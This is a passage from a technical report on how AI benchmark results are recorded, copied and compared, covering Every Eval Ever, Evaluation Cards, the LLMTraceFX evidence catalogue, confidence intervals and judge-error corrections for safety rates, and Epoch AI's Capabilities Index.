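The governance appendix gives an invented example of a substantive disagreement. A contributor copies an agent's score from a leaderboard, and the agent's developers object that the leaderboard used an outdated harness. The maintainers would keep the record, mark it as disputed, link to the discussion and invite the developers to submit a new run. They would not rule on which run was correct. This seems sensible for volunteers who can't rerun the test, but it means a score's inclusion in the database is not evidence that it is right. Batzner and colleagues describe the correction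 process as a proposal because no contribution had yet led to a dispute.

### Numbers that change meaning when copied

The lower_is_better field is required because the same score can be good on one test and poor on another. For example, 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a programming test that measures the share of problems solved. The direction can also differ between versions of the same benchmark. HarmBench reports the share of attacks that succeed, so lower is safer, whereas HELM's version gives higher scores to safer replies. Subtracting one score from 1 would make the directions match, but the two scores would still come from different tests.

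Choosing the wrong denominator is harder to spot. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. To calculate it, an evaluator adds up the model's loss over the whole text (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token), divides by the length of the text and takes the exponential:

perplexity = exp(total loss ÷ length)

Some programs measure length in tokens, others in words or bytes. Batzner and colleagues give these results for the same collection of Wikipedia text, with the same total loss in both columns:

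| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.4687 | 8.7939 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.8605 | 12.2907 |

Researchers often use perplexity to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. If they took 5.47 from a paper as the "before" value and then measured the compressed model at 8.79 with another program, they would wrongly conclude that compression had seriously damaged it.

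The per-word figure is the per-token figure raised to the power of the number of tokens per word. That number depends on how each model splits up text, so no single factor converts one column into the other. The table implies about 1.28 tokens per word for Llama-2-7B and 1.05 for OPT-6.7B. When Every Eval Ever converts a log, it keeps the metric's original name, such as word_perplexity, to show which kind was reported. If a paper gives only "perplexity" as the metric, the contributor has to work out which kind it is.

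The converters can introduce errors. If the converter for EleutherAI's harness logs finds no numeric score for an item, it records a score of 0.0 and marks the item incorrect, so a missing result looks like a wrong answer.

For HELM logs, the converter looks for an exact-match score on each item and, if there is none, compares the model's answer with the reference answer. This method suits multiple-choice questions but not HarmBench, where judges grade free text. Based on this description, the per-item file for a HarmBench run could contain scores unrelated to the judges' grades, even if the overall score was correct. Anyone using converted safety data should check a few items against HELM's own files before relying on it.

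### Rerunning fourteen HELM benchmarks

To see whether the format could help explain differences between runs, Batzner and colleagues reran three older open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen HELM benchmarks. They converted HELM's published results and their own to the common format, matched items by a hash of the full prompt and the correct answer, and counted how often the two scores agreed. They could compare 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

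The three failures were all on Entity-Matching, which asks whether two product listings describe the same product. HELM draws 1,000 pairs of listings from a table, using a fixed random seed so that everyone should get the same pairs. But a newer version of pandas, a Python table library, ordered the rows differently, so the same seed picked different pairs. Because HELM numbers items by position, all 1,000 item numbers still matched even though none of the items were the same. If the researchers had matched items by number, they would have compared answers to unrelated questions without any warning. They confirmed the cause by running HELM with the old and new pandas versions. Rerunning this benchmark exactly requires the pandas version as well as HELM's settings and seed.

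The largest disagreement among the other 39 was Pythia's score on SyntheticReasoning-Natural, a test of simple logical rules. HELM had scored the published answers as zero because they were empty. Pythia had produced text that began with a line break, but HELM's settings treated the line break as the signal to stop, so the software cut everything after it. In the new run, which used Hugging Face's software on local machines instead of the provider Together, the answers were not empty and earned low scores above zero.

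The published zero comes from a fault in that route to the model, not from Pythia's reasoning. The same fault could do more harm on a safety test, where it could raise the score. A judge would probably mark an empty reply to a request for bomb-making instructions as safe, which would make the model look safer than it is.

The converted records made the empty answers easy to find but did not show what caused them. To find the cause, the researchers had to go through HELM's lower-level files and work out where the old software had sent its requests.

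On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the two runs agreed on about 92 percent of scores for each model. Here the likely cause is chance, because the test uses a temperature of 1.0. If a model has probability p of getting a particular score of 1, two independent runs agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

since either both succeed or both fail. If p were 0.04 for every item, agreement would be about 92 percent. When items vary in difficulty, agreement is higher than this formula gives for the average p, by twice the variance of p, because both runs tend to pass the easy items and fail the hard ones. The real comparison was less tidy. HELM's published files have one answer per question, while the new run kept five.

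A few smaller differences remain unexplained, mostly for Pythia. Agreement in this experiment means only that two scores were equal, so two quite different answers that both scored zero count as a match.

### What Evaluation Cards found

Evaluation Cards, a second EvalEval project, is a website that adds benchmark descriptions to the run records and shows what is missing. The paper *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) uses the site to survey public reporting as of 4 June 2026. The sample has 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results (101,843 in the abstract) from 30 organisations. It is weighted towards English-language tests and the largest models. It also can't include everything in Every Eval Ever, where alphaXiv alone accounts for more than 160,000 rows.

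The site computes four signals:

| Signal | Applies to | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Each combination of model, benchmark and metric | Raises a flag if the temperature or the limit on answer length is blank. Agent tests also need the harness, plan and limits. |
| Completeness | Each benchmark | Gives each of 28 fields a score from 0 to 1 and takes the average. |
| Provenance | Each combination | Labels results as first-party, third-party or collaborative, notes whether there is more than one report and lists related risks. |
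| Comparability | Combinations with at least two reports | Raises a flag if the highest and lowest scores differ by more than 5 percent of the metric's range. |

For an ordinary test, the reproducibility signal can be written as

G = 1 − (temperature filled in) × (length limit filled in)

where each bracket is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A single blank makes the product 0 and G equal to 1, which raises the flag. Reuel and colleagues found at least one blank in 48,698 of 50,461 combinations, or 96.5 percent. The length limit was missing from 95.6 percent and the temperature from 93.9 percent.

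The test is strict but very limited, because a result with a temperature and a length limit passes even if nobody recorded the prompt or the harness. LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores could both have passed, although they differed because of the harness. For agent tests, every combination lacked the plan and limits. That may partly reflect the choice of fields, because Inspect's logs contain a "plan" and other harnesses may not have one under that name.

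Reuel and colleagues also looked at 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and a third party had reported results. On average, the third-party rows had 16.6 percent of the basic reproducibility fields filled in, compared with 0.0 percent for the developers' rows.

Independent confirmation was rare. Only one party had reported results for 98.2 percent of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark. Scores diverged by more than the threshold in 7.2 percent of the roughly 900 pairs with several parties, but in 51.9 percent (94 of 181) of the groups of results from different organisations. Most of the 900 pairs probably had no metric that two organisations had reported in a form the site could compare. The 51.9 percent is therefore the better guide to how often comparable scores disagree, though it comes from a small and unusual set.

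The threshold also doesn't account for chance. Two of Epoch AI's runs of gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with the same setup could differ enough in score to trigger the flag.

The number of models with divergent scores also depends on what counts as a party. The paper's formula treats a party as a type of evaluator, so two independent labs would count as one. For MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the paper's text reports 6 models whose scores diverge between parties, while a screenshot of the site shows 82 of 172 models diverging between sources. The difference between parties and sources probably explains much of that gap.

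All of these counts depend on matching names correctly. In a hand-checked sample, the matching program was right for 98.3 percent of models but only 77.4 percent of benchmarks. If it splits one benchmark into two, two reports of the same test each look like the only report of a different test, which raises the 98.2 percent figure. If it merges two benchmarks, their scores appear to conflict. In one of the paper's examples of disagreement, Hugging Face reports 20.9 percent on MMLU-Pro for "Llama 3.2" and Arcadia Impact reports 61.8 percent. Llama 3.2 is a family of models with 1 to 90 billion parameters, and the name alone doesn't specify the size, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

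Only 0.8 percent of safety benchmark results came solely from the developer, compared with 15.1 percent of agent benchmark results. Public safety leaderboards are easy to collect, but a developer's internal safety tests are counted only if somebody converts them, so the low figure doesn't show that outsiders check nearly all safety claims.

### Whose omission is it?

A field can be blank because the contributor copied only the score, because the detail was in another file, or because there was nothing to report. Some reasoning models, for example, don't let users set a temperature. The EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart* guide nevertheless treats every undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made".

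One of the records that Reuel and colleagues print shows the problem. It contains GPT-4o's results from HELM Capabilities, another Stanford leaderboard. HELM's version and the inference platform are both "unknown", and the entries printed in full have no temperature. HELM does record such settings, and Every Eval Ever's converter reads the temperature and length limit from HELM's run files, but this record came from the leaderboard's summary file. A platform that used the run files could have filled the gaps, although Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps belong to the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources.

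The completeness signal depends even more on what data the collectors had. Most of its 28 fields come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, a set of machine-written benchmark descriptions that covers only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a description score 93 percent for completeness and the rest score 11 percent. The median over all benchmarks is 10.7 percent, or three of the 28 fields. Since two thirds of the benchmarks have no description, the median mostly reflects how many descriptions have been written, and is very weak evidence that the benchmarks' creators documented them badly.

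The 0.0 percent for developers is suspicious as well. Developers do publish some settings, as OpenAI did with the default temperature in its gpt-oss code, so an average of zero over 180 pairs suggests that the developers' scores came through a source that didn't include settings. The labels may be unreliable too. As of July 2026, the EvalEval Coalition had an open complaint about inconsistent use of evaluator_relationship. A proposed fix for LLM Stats, a site that collects other people's scores, would base the label on who produced a score rather than who republished it. The comparison between developers and third parties shouldn't be used to rank their openness until somebody has checked the original documents.

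The headline figure has also changed quickly. By November 2026, EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, the project's live home page, listed 134,652 combinations, of which 78 percent lacked at least one setup item. The project probably added collections with better records, changed which items it counts, or both, since evaluators are unlikely to have documented thousands of old results in five months.

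The objection explains only part of the gap. The scoring method behind LLaMA 65B's MMLU result and the settings behind the AI companies' conflicting tables of September 2026 were missing from the sources themselves. A policymaker who has only a leaderboard's summary page also lacks the temperature, even if a log file records it. The 96.5 percent figure accurately describes the database in June, but it overstates by an unknown amount how many evaluators failed to disclose these two settings.

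The wording of a claim should reflect this. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* explains a blank as "not reported" and offers a sample sentence about the share of a model's results that are "fully documented". A safer sentence would give the date and the fields without implying that anyone is at fault for the blanks: "On 4 June 2026, 202 of the 213 GPT-5 results in Evaluation Cards had no recorded temperature, no recorded length limit, or neither."

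A small audit could estimate how much of the gap is due to the collectors. Someone could draw a random sample of 200 records with a blank temperature, open each source, and note whether the source omits the temperature, the contributor missed it, or the setting doesn't apply. The margin of error on each share would be at most about seven percentage points. The format could then use a separate code for each reason. At present, contributors can either leave out the inference platform or write "unknown". The database has 184,929 rows with the platform left out and 42,260 with "unknown", and there is no way to tell whether anyone looked for the missing information.

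## A catalogue that stores file hashes and claim limits as data

Every Eval Ever accepts records with blank fields. LLMTraceFX, a small open-source project by the software developer Siddhant Khare, is stricter. Its evidence catalogue covers nine experiments on the speed, cost and memory use of language models. It is not a safety benchmark, but it has explicit fields for two things that most benchmark records lack: hashes of the files behind each result, and a list of what the result does and doesn't support.

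*A benchmark result without lineage is just a screenshot* (Khare, 2026) describes the catalogue as it stood in September 2026. It starts with an imaginary screenshot that shows a model's time to first token as 412 milliseconds. Nobody can interpret that number without knowing the model version, the machine, and when the program started and stopped timing. Some programs stop at the first byte of the reply and others at the first visible word.

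Five of the nine entries describe experiments that failed or never started. Three were attempts to run Qwen3.8-27B on a Mac that ran out of memory. The other two never started, one because its estimated cost was $48.22 against a limit of $10, and the other because the model needed 328 gigabytes of memory and the rented hardware had 128. Khare keeps these entries because a catalogue of only completed runs would give a biased picture, and because a later reader might otherwise wonder why an obvious comparison is missing.

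### How the software checks a file

The catalogue starts from a registry, a list that Khare maintains of each source, its files and the program that should check them. The routine for each file has six steps:

1. Take only files that the registry names. The software doesn't follow links in a project's documentation or pick up other files that look like results.
2. Work out where the file really is, and reject it if it lies outside the public folder.
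3. Read no more than a fixed number of bytes.
4. Compute the file's SHA-256 digest.
5. Compare the digest with the one in the catalogue.
6. Run a verifier written for that kind of source.

Step 2 checks the path because a registry entry could contain a path such as "../private/results.json", or name a shortcut that leads to another folder. Without the check, the software could read a private file and certify it as public evidence. The size limit stops a huge file from tying up the checker. The software hashes each file before the verifier runs, so the verifier only interprets bytes that match the hash in the catalogue.

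Eight verifiers cover the nine sources. One checks whether a tool that measures GPU activity attributes work to the right program. In five test recordings, Khare launched a known number of operations (400, 250, 120, 77 and 133), and the tool's count for the program matched every time. Other programs accounted for between 36.5 and 57.5 percent of the intervals in each full recording, so a total for the whole machine would have been badly wrong. The verifier for models accessed over the internet counts a reply as complete only if it ended normally. A similar check for empty replies would have caught the blank Pythia answers that HELM scored as zero.

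The software also checks the catalogue as a whole. Two entries can't share an identifier, a link can't point to an entry that doesn't exist, and a chain of support can't be circular, as when a report supports a claim that validates the report. If any check fails, the software publishes nothing.

As Khare points out, a matching digest cannot show who created the file, when, or whether the measurement captured everything that mattered. Khare doesn't call the evidence signed, because establishing who made a file requires a digital signature or something similar.

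These limits matter a good deal because one person, Khare, ran the experiments and wrote both the registry and the article. If Khare replaced a result file and updated its digest, every check would still pass, and only someone who had kept the old digest would notice. The article makes such a change easier to detect by printing the digest of the whole catalogue file, which begins f155ae63, and the exact code revision the file came from.

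### The matrix of 63 cells

Khare lists what each entry supports in a matrix with nine rows and seven columns. Every cell has one of three values: supported, unsupported or not applicable. Here is the matrix with the three out-of-memory entries combined, since their values are identical ("yes" means supported, "no" unsupported and "n/a" not applicable):

| Entry | Timing | Quality | Cost | Memory | Process attribution | Model fit | Deployment readiness |
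|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash through OpenRouter | yes | yes | yes | no | n/a | no | no |
| Qwen3-8B on a Mac | yes | yes | n/a | yes | n/a | yes | no |
| Qwen3.8-27B on a Mac, out of memory (three entries) | yes | no | n/a | yes | n/a | yes | no |
| Qwen3-8B on an RTX 4090 graphics card | yes | yes | yes | yes | n/a | yes | no |
| Test of the activity-measuring tool | no | n/a | n/a | no | yes | n/a | n/a |
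| Refused, over budget | no | no | yes | no | n/a | no | yes |
| Refused, too little memory | no | no | yes | yes | n/a | yes | yes |

With the combined row counted three times, 28 cells are supported, 19 are unsupported and 16 are not applicable. "Unsupported" means that the evidence is relevant to the question but doesn't establish an answer. For example, the test of the measuring tool recorded the number of operations on the graphics chip but not how busy the chip was. "Not applicable" means that the question doesn't arise, as with the price of an online service when the model ran on Khare's own computer.

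The matrix is imprecise, and in two cases it could easily mislead a reader who sees nothing else. It marks deployment readiness as supported for the experiment that was refused as over budget, but Khare's text lists deployment readiness among the things this refusal doesn't prove. Perhaps "supported" means only that the entry supports some claim under that heading, such as "this plan was not ready to run". The matrix also marks timing as supported for the three runs that ran out of memory. At least one of them failed before producing any tokens, so it can't support any claim about how fast the model answers. It would be safer for each cell to contain the sentence that the evidence supports.

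An empty cell would be a fourth state, "missing", meaning that nobody has declared a value. The software treats this as an error in the catalogue, not as a "no", which avoids the ambiguity of Every Eval Ever's blank fields. But the rule is practical mainly because Khare has nine entries and produced all of them. It would reject most of a collection of 230,000 results copied from other people's websites.

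When a run fails before the first token, the catalogue records the time to first token as null, meaning that no value exists. Zero would mean that the token arrived instantly. If two runs produce their first tokens in 400 and 500 milliseconds and a third run fails, the average of the measured times is 450 milliseconds. Storing the failure as zero would lower the average to 300 milliseconds and make the system look faster than it was.

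Khare also insists that citing a verified result does not verify the text that cites it. For the RTX 4090 entry, for example, Khare ran Qwen3-8B on the card with and without first compiling the model into faster code. The compiled version took 54.5 seconds longer to start but saved 5.8 seconds over 12 requests. If that pattern repeated, the compiled version would make up the lost time at request 113. That figure is a projection from only 12 requests, and the two versions gave answers of different lengths to four of them. If an article cited the entry for that figure, every digest would match, but only because the software checks the files, not whether they support the article's sentence.

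The catalogue labels each of its six links by meaning to make such gaps visible. Four labels indicate that two entries used the same model, one marks a comparison, and one indicates that an experiment reused another's workload. None indicates that one entry confirms another.

### What twelve benchmark papers disclose

Benchmark papers record much less than this. An audit from May 2026 examined the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four older question-and-answer ones. It scored each paper on how fully it disclosed five items: the benchmark's identity, the harness and test environment, the model settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. It did not score the older benchmarks on the harness. Each item got 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. The average was 0.38 for the agent benchmarks and 0.66 for the older ones.

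None of the eight agent papers fully fixed its test environment by content hash. Agents usually work inside a container, a packaged copy of an operating system and its software, which testers download as an image. People often refer to an image by a tag, but the image's owner can later move that tag to a different image. An image also has a SHA-256 digest, and downloading by digest gives exactly the specified version, according to the documentation of Docker, which many benchmarks use for containers. Seven of the papers described their environment in some form but gave no digest. Leaving out the digest can change results. For example, HELM's Entity-Matching test depended on an old version of pandas, which a container fixed by digest would have kept.

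The audit's averages are rough. A single auditor scored all the papers in one pass, two of them from an abstract and a code repository because the full text would not convert. The scoring of cost, where the two groups differ most, also looks uneven. MBPP, a classical programming benchmark, got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while SWE-bench, an agent benchmark, got zero because it reported training time but not the cost of running the test. If MBPP had also got zero, the classical average would be 0.59. The audit suggests that the harness score pulls the agent average down, but in its own table, removing that score lowers the average to 0.36.

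A gap between the two groups remains after these corrections, though twelve papers are too few to say much about benchmarks in general. The finding about digests is firmer because it needs almost no judgment. The audit measured only what the papers disclose, so a careful experiment can score lower than a badly designed one.

### A full record for one safety result

The same fields suit a safety test. Suppose an imaginary company, Example Lab, gives its model 1,200 harmful requests, and an automated judge marks 18 of the answers as violating the company's rules. The rate is 18 ÷ 1,200, or 1.5 percent. A full record could look like this, with invented hashes shortened to fit:

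| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Count | 18 violating answers to 1,200 prompts |
| Rate | 1.5 percent; 95 percent Wilson interval 0.95 to 2.36 percent |
| Source locator | Example Lab, *Model A Safety Report*, version 2, page 14, row "Model A", column "Violations"; read on 2 November 2026 |
| Snapshot | report-v2.pdf, SHA-256 7be1…40c9 |
| Input | answers.jsonl, one row per prompt with the answer and the judge's label; SHA-256 9d41…e07b |
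| Test setup | Exact identifiers of the model and the judge; temperature 0; one answer per prompt; harness revision 81fa…6d |
| Completion | 1,200 answers received and graded; no errors; nothing excluded |
| Script | violation_rate.py, revision 4c1d…92; Python 3.13.5 |
| Output | summary.json, SHA-256 c358…1fa6 |
| Supported | "The judge marked 18 of Model A's 1,200 answers to this set of prompts as violating." |
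| Unsupported | "Model A gives harmful answers to 1.5 percent of users' requests." "Model A is safe to release." |
| Not applicable | Claims about speed or price |

To check the result, a reader first hashes the input file. If the digest doesn't match the one in the catalogue, the reader has a different file and can't usefully compare results yet. If it matches, the reader runs the listed version of the script and hashes the output. A matching output digest means the reader has reproduced the company's calculation exactly. If the output digest doesn't match, the likely cause is the script or the software around it. The output comparison works only if the script writes its output in a canonical form. The reader should also check that the figure on page 14 of the report is 18, because comparing digests can't detect a copying error between the file and the report.

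The interval shows how much the rate could vary by chance with this many prompts. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the agency's statistics handbook, gives the Wilson formula, which in simplified notation is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p = 0.015 and n = 1,200, this becomes (0.01660 ± 0.00706) ÷ 1.0032, which gives 0.95 and 2.36 percent. The interval contains every true rate that a standard statistical test would not reject after seeing 18 violations.

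The more common formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.81 to 2.19 percent. The difference is small here but grows as violations become rarer. With three violations in 1,200, the common formula puts the lower limit below zero, which is impossible for a rate. With no violations, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the test had proved that the model never misbehaves, while the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 0.32 percent.

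*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such formulas on simulated benchmarks with known true rates. With 100 questions, 95 percent intervals from the common formula contained the true rate 92.5 percent of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and gives short code that computes either from the number of successes and the number of questions. The Wilson interval is also a useful check on Khare's matrix, which marks quality as supported for the two GLM models. Each model passed all four tests, and the interval for that result starts at 51 percent.

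Both formulas assume that the prompts are independent. If Example Lab had written 300 requests and reworded each one four ways, a model that failed one version would probably fail the others too, and the true uncertainty would be larger than the formulas give. The record should therefore include how the prompts were made.

### Errors by the automated judge

The Wilson interval also takes every label from the judge as correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how mistakes by a judge distort a reported rate. Their formula, rewritten for violations, is

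flagged rate = r × s + (1 − r) × f

where r is the true rate of violations, s is the share of violating answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake. Solving for the true rate gives

r = (flagged rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

When violations are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can greatly inflate the measured violation rate. A judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of safe answers will flag about 12 of the 1,200 even if the model never breaks a rule. If that judge also catches every real violation, the 18 flagged answers imply about 6 real violations, or 0.5 percent, which is well below the Wilson interval. If the judge instead raises no false alarms but misses a fifth of the violations, the true number is 22 or 23.

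Lee and colleagues estimate s and f from a set of answers that people have also labelled, then use them to correct the rate. This takes many labels when the rate is so low. Suppose people check 200 safe answers and find that the judge flagged two of them. The Wilson interval for its false-alarm rate is then 0.3 to 3.6 percent, which is far too wide to correct a reported rate of 1.5 percent. It would take less work for people to read all 18 flagged answers to identify the false alarms, and then a sample of the other 1,182 to look for misses.

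Reusing one correction for a judge's errors across several models is risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality by adding the share of right answers it accepts to the share of wrong answers it rejects, then subtracting 1. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores 0. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In Fiedler's case study, applying one shared correction to two models made the more accurate model appear clearly less accurate. Fiedler recommends stating whether a score has been corrected for the judge's errors and which sources of random variation its interval covers. The record for Example Lab should add that the rate is uncorrected and that the interval covers only variation from the choice of prompts.

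### Why "2%" is not enough

Suppose Example Lab rounds the rate to a whole number and reports "2%". If exact halves round up, the actual rate could be anything from 1.5 percent to just below 2.5 percent. With 1,200 prompts, the count could be anywhere from 18 to 29, and the highest count is 61 percent larger than the lowest.

A reader who has only the "2%" can't recover the interval. Treating it as exactly 2 percent implies 24 violations and an interval of 1.35 to 2.96 percent. The correct interval for 18 violations is 0.95 to 2.36 percent, and for 29 it would be 1.69 to 3.45 percent.

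Rounding can also hide a change or exaggerate one. If the next version of the model has 29 violations out of 1,200 instead of 18, both rates round to 2%. If it has 17, the reported rate falls from 2% to 1% because of a single answer. One decimal place helps, since 1.5% can only mean 18 violations, but 1.8% could mean 21 or 22. It is therefore safer to store the count and the total and calculate the percentage from them.

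Even the range of 18 to 29 depends on how the software rounds. Python's standard rounding function sends exact halves to the nearest even number, according to the documentation quoted by serhiy.storchaka (2018) in a reply on Python's bug tracker. It rounds both 1.5 and 2.5 to 2, so "2%" also fits 30 violations. A spreadsheet that rounds halves up would print "3%" for the same 30, so the record needs the name and version of the software that did the rounding.

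## Epoch AI's benchmark database: combining scores from many sources

Example Lab's record covers one test of one model. Tracking AI progress over several years requires scores for hundreds of models. No single benchmark stays useful that long, because new models soon score near 100 percent on it, and older models score near zero on the harder tests that replace it. Epoch AI collects scores from many benchmarks in a public database, the Benchmarking Hub, and combines them into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

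The database keeps "Epoch AI internal runs", which are results from tests Epoch AI ran itself, separate from "External runs", which it collected from other sources. For most of its own runs, Epoch AI publishes a log of every exchange with the model and the score for each answer. It has no such detail for external runs, so it lists where each score came from in the Source and Source link columns. Epoch AI prefers official leaderboards kept by a benchmark's creators, and relies on those creators to verify submitted results.

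These columns are a good start on a source locator, but the linked pages can change. The suggested citation in Epoch AI's *AI Benchmarking Hub* (2024) includes the access date but cites the whole hub rather than a specific row. Anyone quoting a single score should also save the downloadable data file and record the row's source.

Sources sometimes report different scores for the same model. Anthropic reported 65 percent on GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model it released in October 2024. Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and got a mean of 55 percent, plus or minus 3 points. It published its own figure and attributed the gap to test settings, but said it often can't find the exact cause because other testers don't report their prompt and temperature. A ten-point gap is probably not typical, since Epoch AI later found that developers' scores on this test match independent runs. Epoch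 AI says it prefers official leaderboards, but it describes no procedure for resolving conflicts between two outside sources.

### What goes into the index

The index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI ran 13 of the benchmarks itself and took scores for another 32 from outside leaderboards and 14 from developers' reports. The developer-reported benchmarks are mostly older tests such as MMLU and GSM8k.

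Epoch AI changes the scores before using them. It rescales each benchmark so that random guessing counts as 0 and the highest achievable score counts as 1:

adjusted score = (raw score − guessing score) ÷ (highest achievable score − guessing score)

On GPQA Diamond, where guessing gets 25 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's raw score of 55 percent becomes 40 percent after adjustment. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43 percent of the problems in its three lower tiers. The highest achievable score on those tiers is therefore 57 percent, so a raw score of 40 percent becomes 70 percent. It would be wrong to mix raw and adjusted scores in one table, even though both are correct.

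If a model has several scores on one benchmark, from different providers or reasoning settings, Epoch AI takes the highest. This sensibly discards low scores caused by a provider's outages, like GLM-4.6's. But it favours models that people have tested more often, because the highest of ten noisy scores tends to exceed a single score. It also keeps copying errors that raise a score but may discard those that lower it.

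### From scores to abilities

The index adapts item response theory, a method for comparing students who took different exams. The usual form of the theory works from individual answers, whereas the index uses whole benchmark scores, because many benchmarks publish nothing else. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and e is about 2.718. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how fast the expected score rises as ability increases. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 points of ability on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI.

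The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and measures every other model against them. The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), instead sets the scale using an old benchmark, WinoGrande, so GPT-5 scores 2.65 on that scale.

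One of the anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has an ambiguous name because Anthropic released two models under it, in June and October 2024. Ho and colleagues rate them at 1.81 and 1.97, a difference that would be roughly four or five points on the index's scale. Epoch AI doesn't specify in its description of the method which of the two is set to 130.

Epoch AI uses Bayesian statistics to estimate uncertainty. It starts from broad assumptions, for example that every ability within a very wide range is equally likely. A sampling program then draws thousands of combinations of abilities, difficulties and slopes, favouring those that fit the observed scores. Epoch AI rescales each draw so that the two anchors sit at 130 and 150. A model's ECI is its average ability across the rescaled draws, and its 90 percent credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The anchors have no interval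 because their values are the same in every rescaled draw.

The method also allows for noise in each score, with a standard deviation of

2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

where μ is the expected score and σ is the benchmark's own noise level at a score of 50 percent. If σ is 0.1, scores typically stray by 10 points around 50 percent but by only 6 points around 90 percent. Epoch AI estimates σ separately for each benchmark, so erratic benchmarks carry less weight.

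Models with few informative scores don't get an ECI. *Methodology* requires at least four adjusted scores between 0.1 and 0.9, but *Included benchmarks* mentions only a minimum of four scores.

### Three models, two benchmarks and a missing score

A small invented example shows how the index handles gaps. Nobody has run model C on the easy test:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 12% |
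| B | 73% | 27% |
| C | missing | 50% |

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that both slopes are known to be 0.1 and that A is the anchor, at 130. Rearranging the formula gives the distance between a model and a benchmark from a score p:

C − D = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ α

A scored 50 percent on the easy test, so the test's difficulty equals A's ability, 130. B scored 73 percent, which puts its ability about 10 points higher, at 140. On the hard test, A's score puts its ability about 20 points below the test's difficulty, and B's score puts its ability about 10 points below, so both results give a difficulty of 150. C scored 50 percent on the hard test, so its ability is also 150. That is 20 points above the easy test's difficulty, so the formula predicts that C would score 88 percent on the easy test.

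Now suppose somebody copies A's 12 percent on the hard test as 21 percent. Judging by A, the hard test's difficulty is about 143, but judging by B it is still 150. No set of abilities fits all five scores exactly any more. Choosing the values that minimise the squared errors in the distances gives this result:

| Quantity | Correct data | A's score miscopied |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of A (anchor) | 130 | 130 |
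| Ability of B | 140 | 137 |
| Ability of C | 150 | 145 |
| Difficulty of the easy test | 130 | 128 |
| Difficulty of the hard test | 150 | 145 |
| C's predicted score on the easy test | 88% | 84% |

B and C both drop, although their own scores are correct. A stays the same only because it is the anchor. C drops more than B because its only score is on the hard test, which now looks easier than it is, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to about 8.

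The real index has far more data, so one typo would usually do much less damage. Errors in the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 deserve the most attention, because they can shift or stretch the scale for all the other models.

### Orderings and trends

According to Epoch AI, an ECI value is meaningful only in comparison with other models' values. The index can be used to compare models' performance across the included benchmarks and to measure how fast the best scores are rising. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. OpenAI's o3, with an ECI of 147.1 (interval 145.3 to 148.5), is clearly above o1-mini, at 136.6 (133.0 to 138.0). It is less clearly above Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3), because their intervals overlap.

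*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) also uses the index to measure how far the models tested in academic papers lag behind the best available ones. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 ECI points, but Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the testing date for most of them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may differ in other ways, but the drop suggests that the measured gap depends heavily on testing dates, which most papers don't report.

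An ECI value also needs a date, because Epoch AI fits all the data together and a new benchmark can change the ECI of a model that has no new scores. Ho and colleagues used 38 benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Overview* counted 41 in June 2026, and there are now 59. Epoch AI has also changed the method. The earlier version estimated abilities by minimising squared errors in the scores, and estimated uncertainty by resampling the data. Scores from Anthropic's internal version, which adds private benchmarks, are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones.

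The index doesn't measure safety. Its 59 benchmarks include none of the five in HELM Safety, and a model could gain 20 points without becoming any more likely to refuse a dangerous request.

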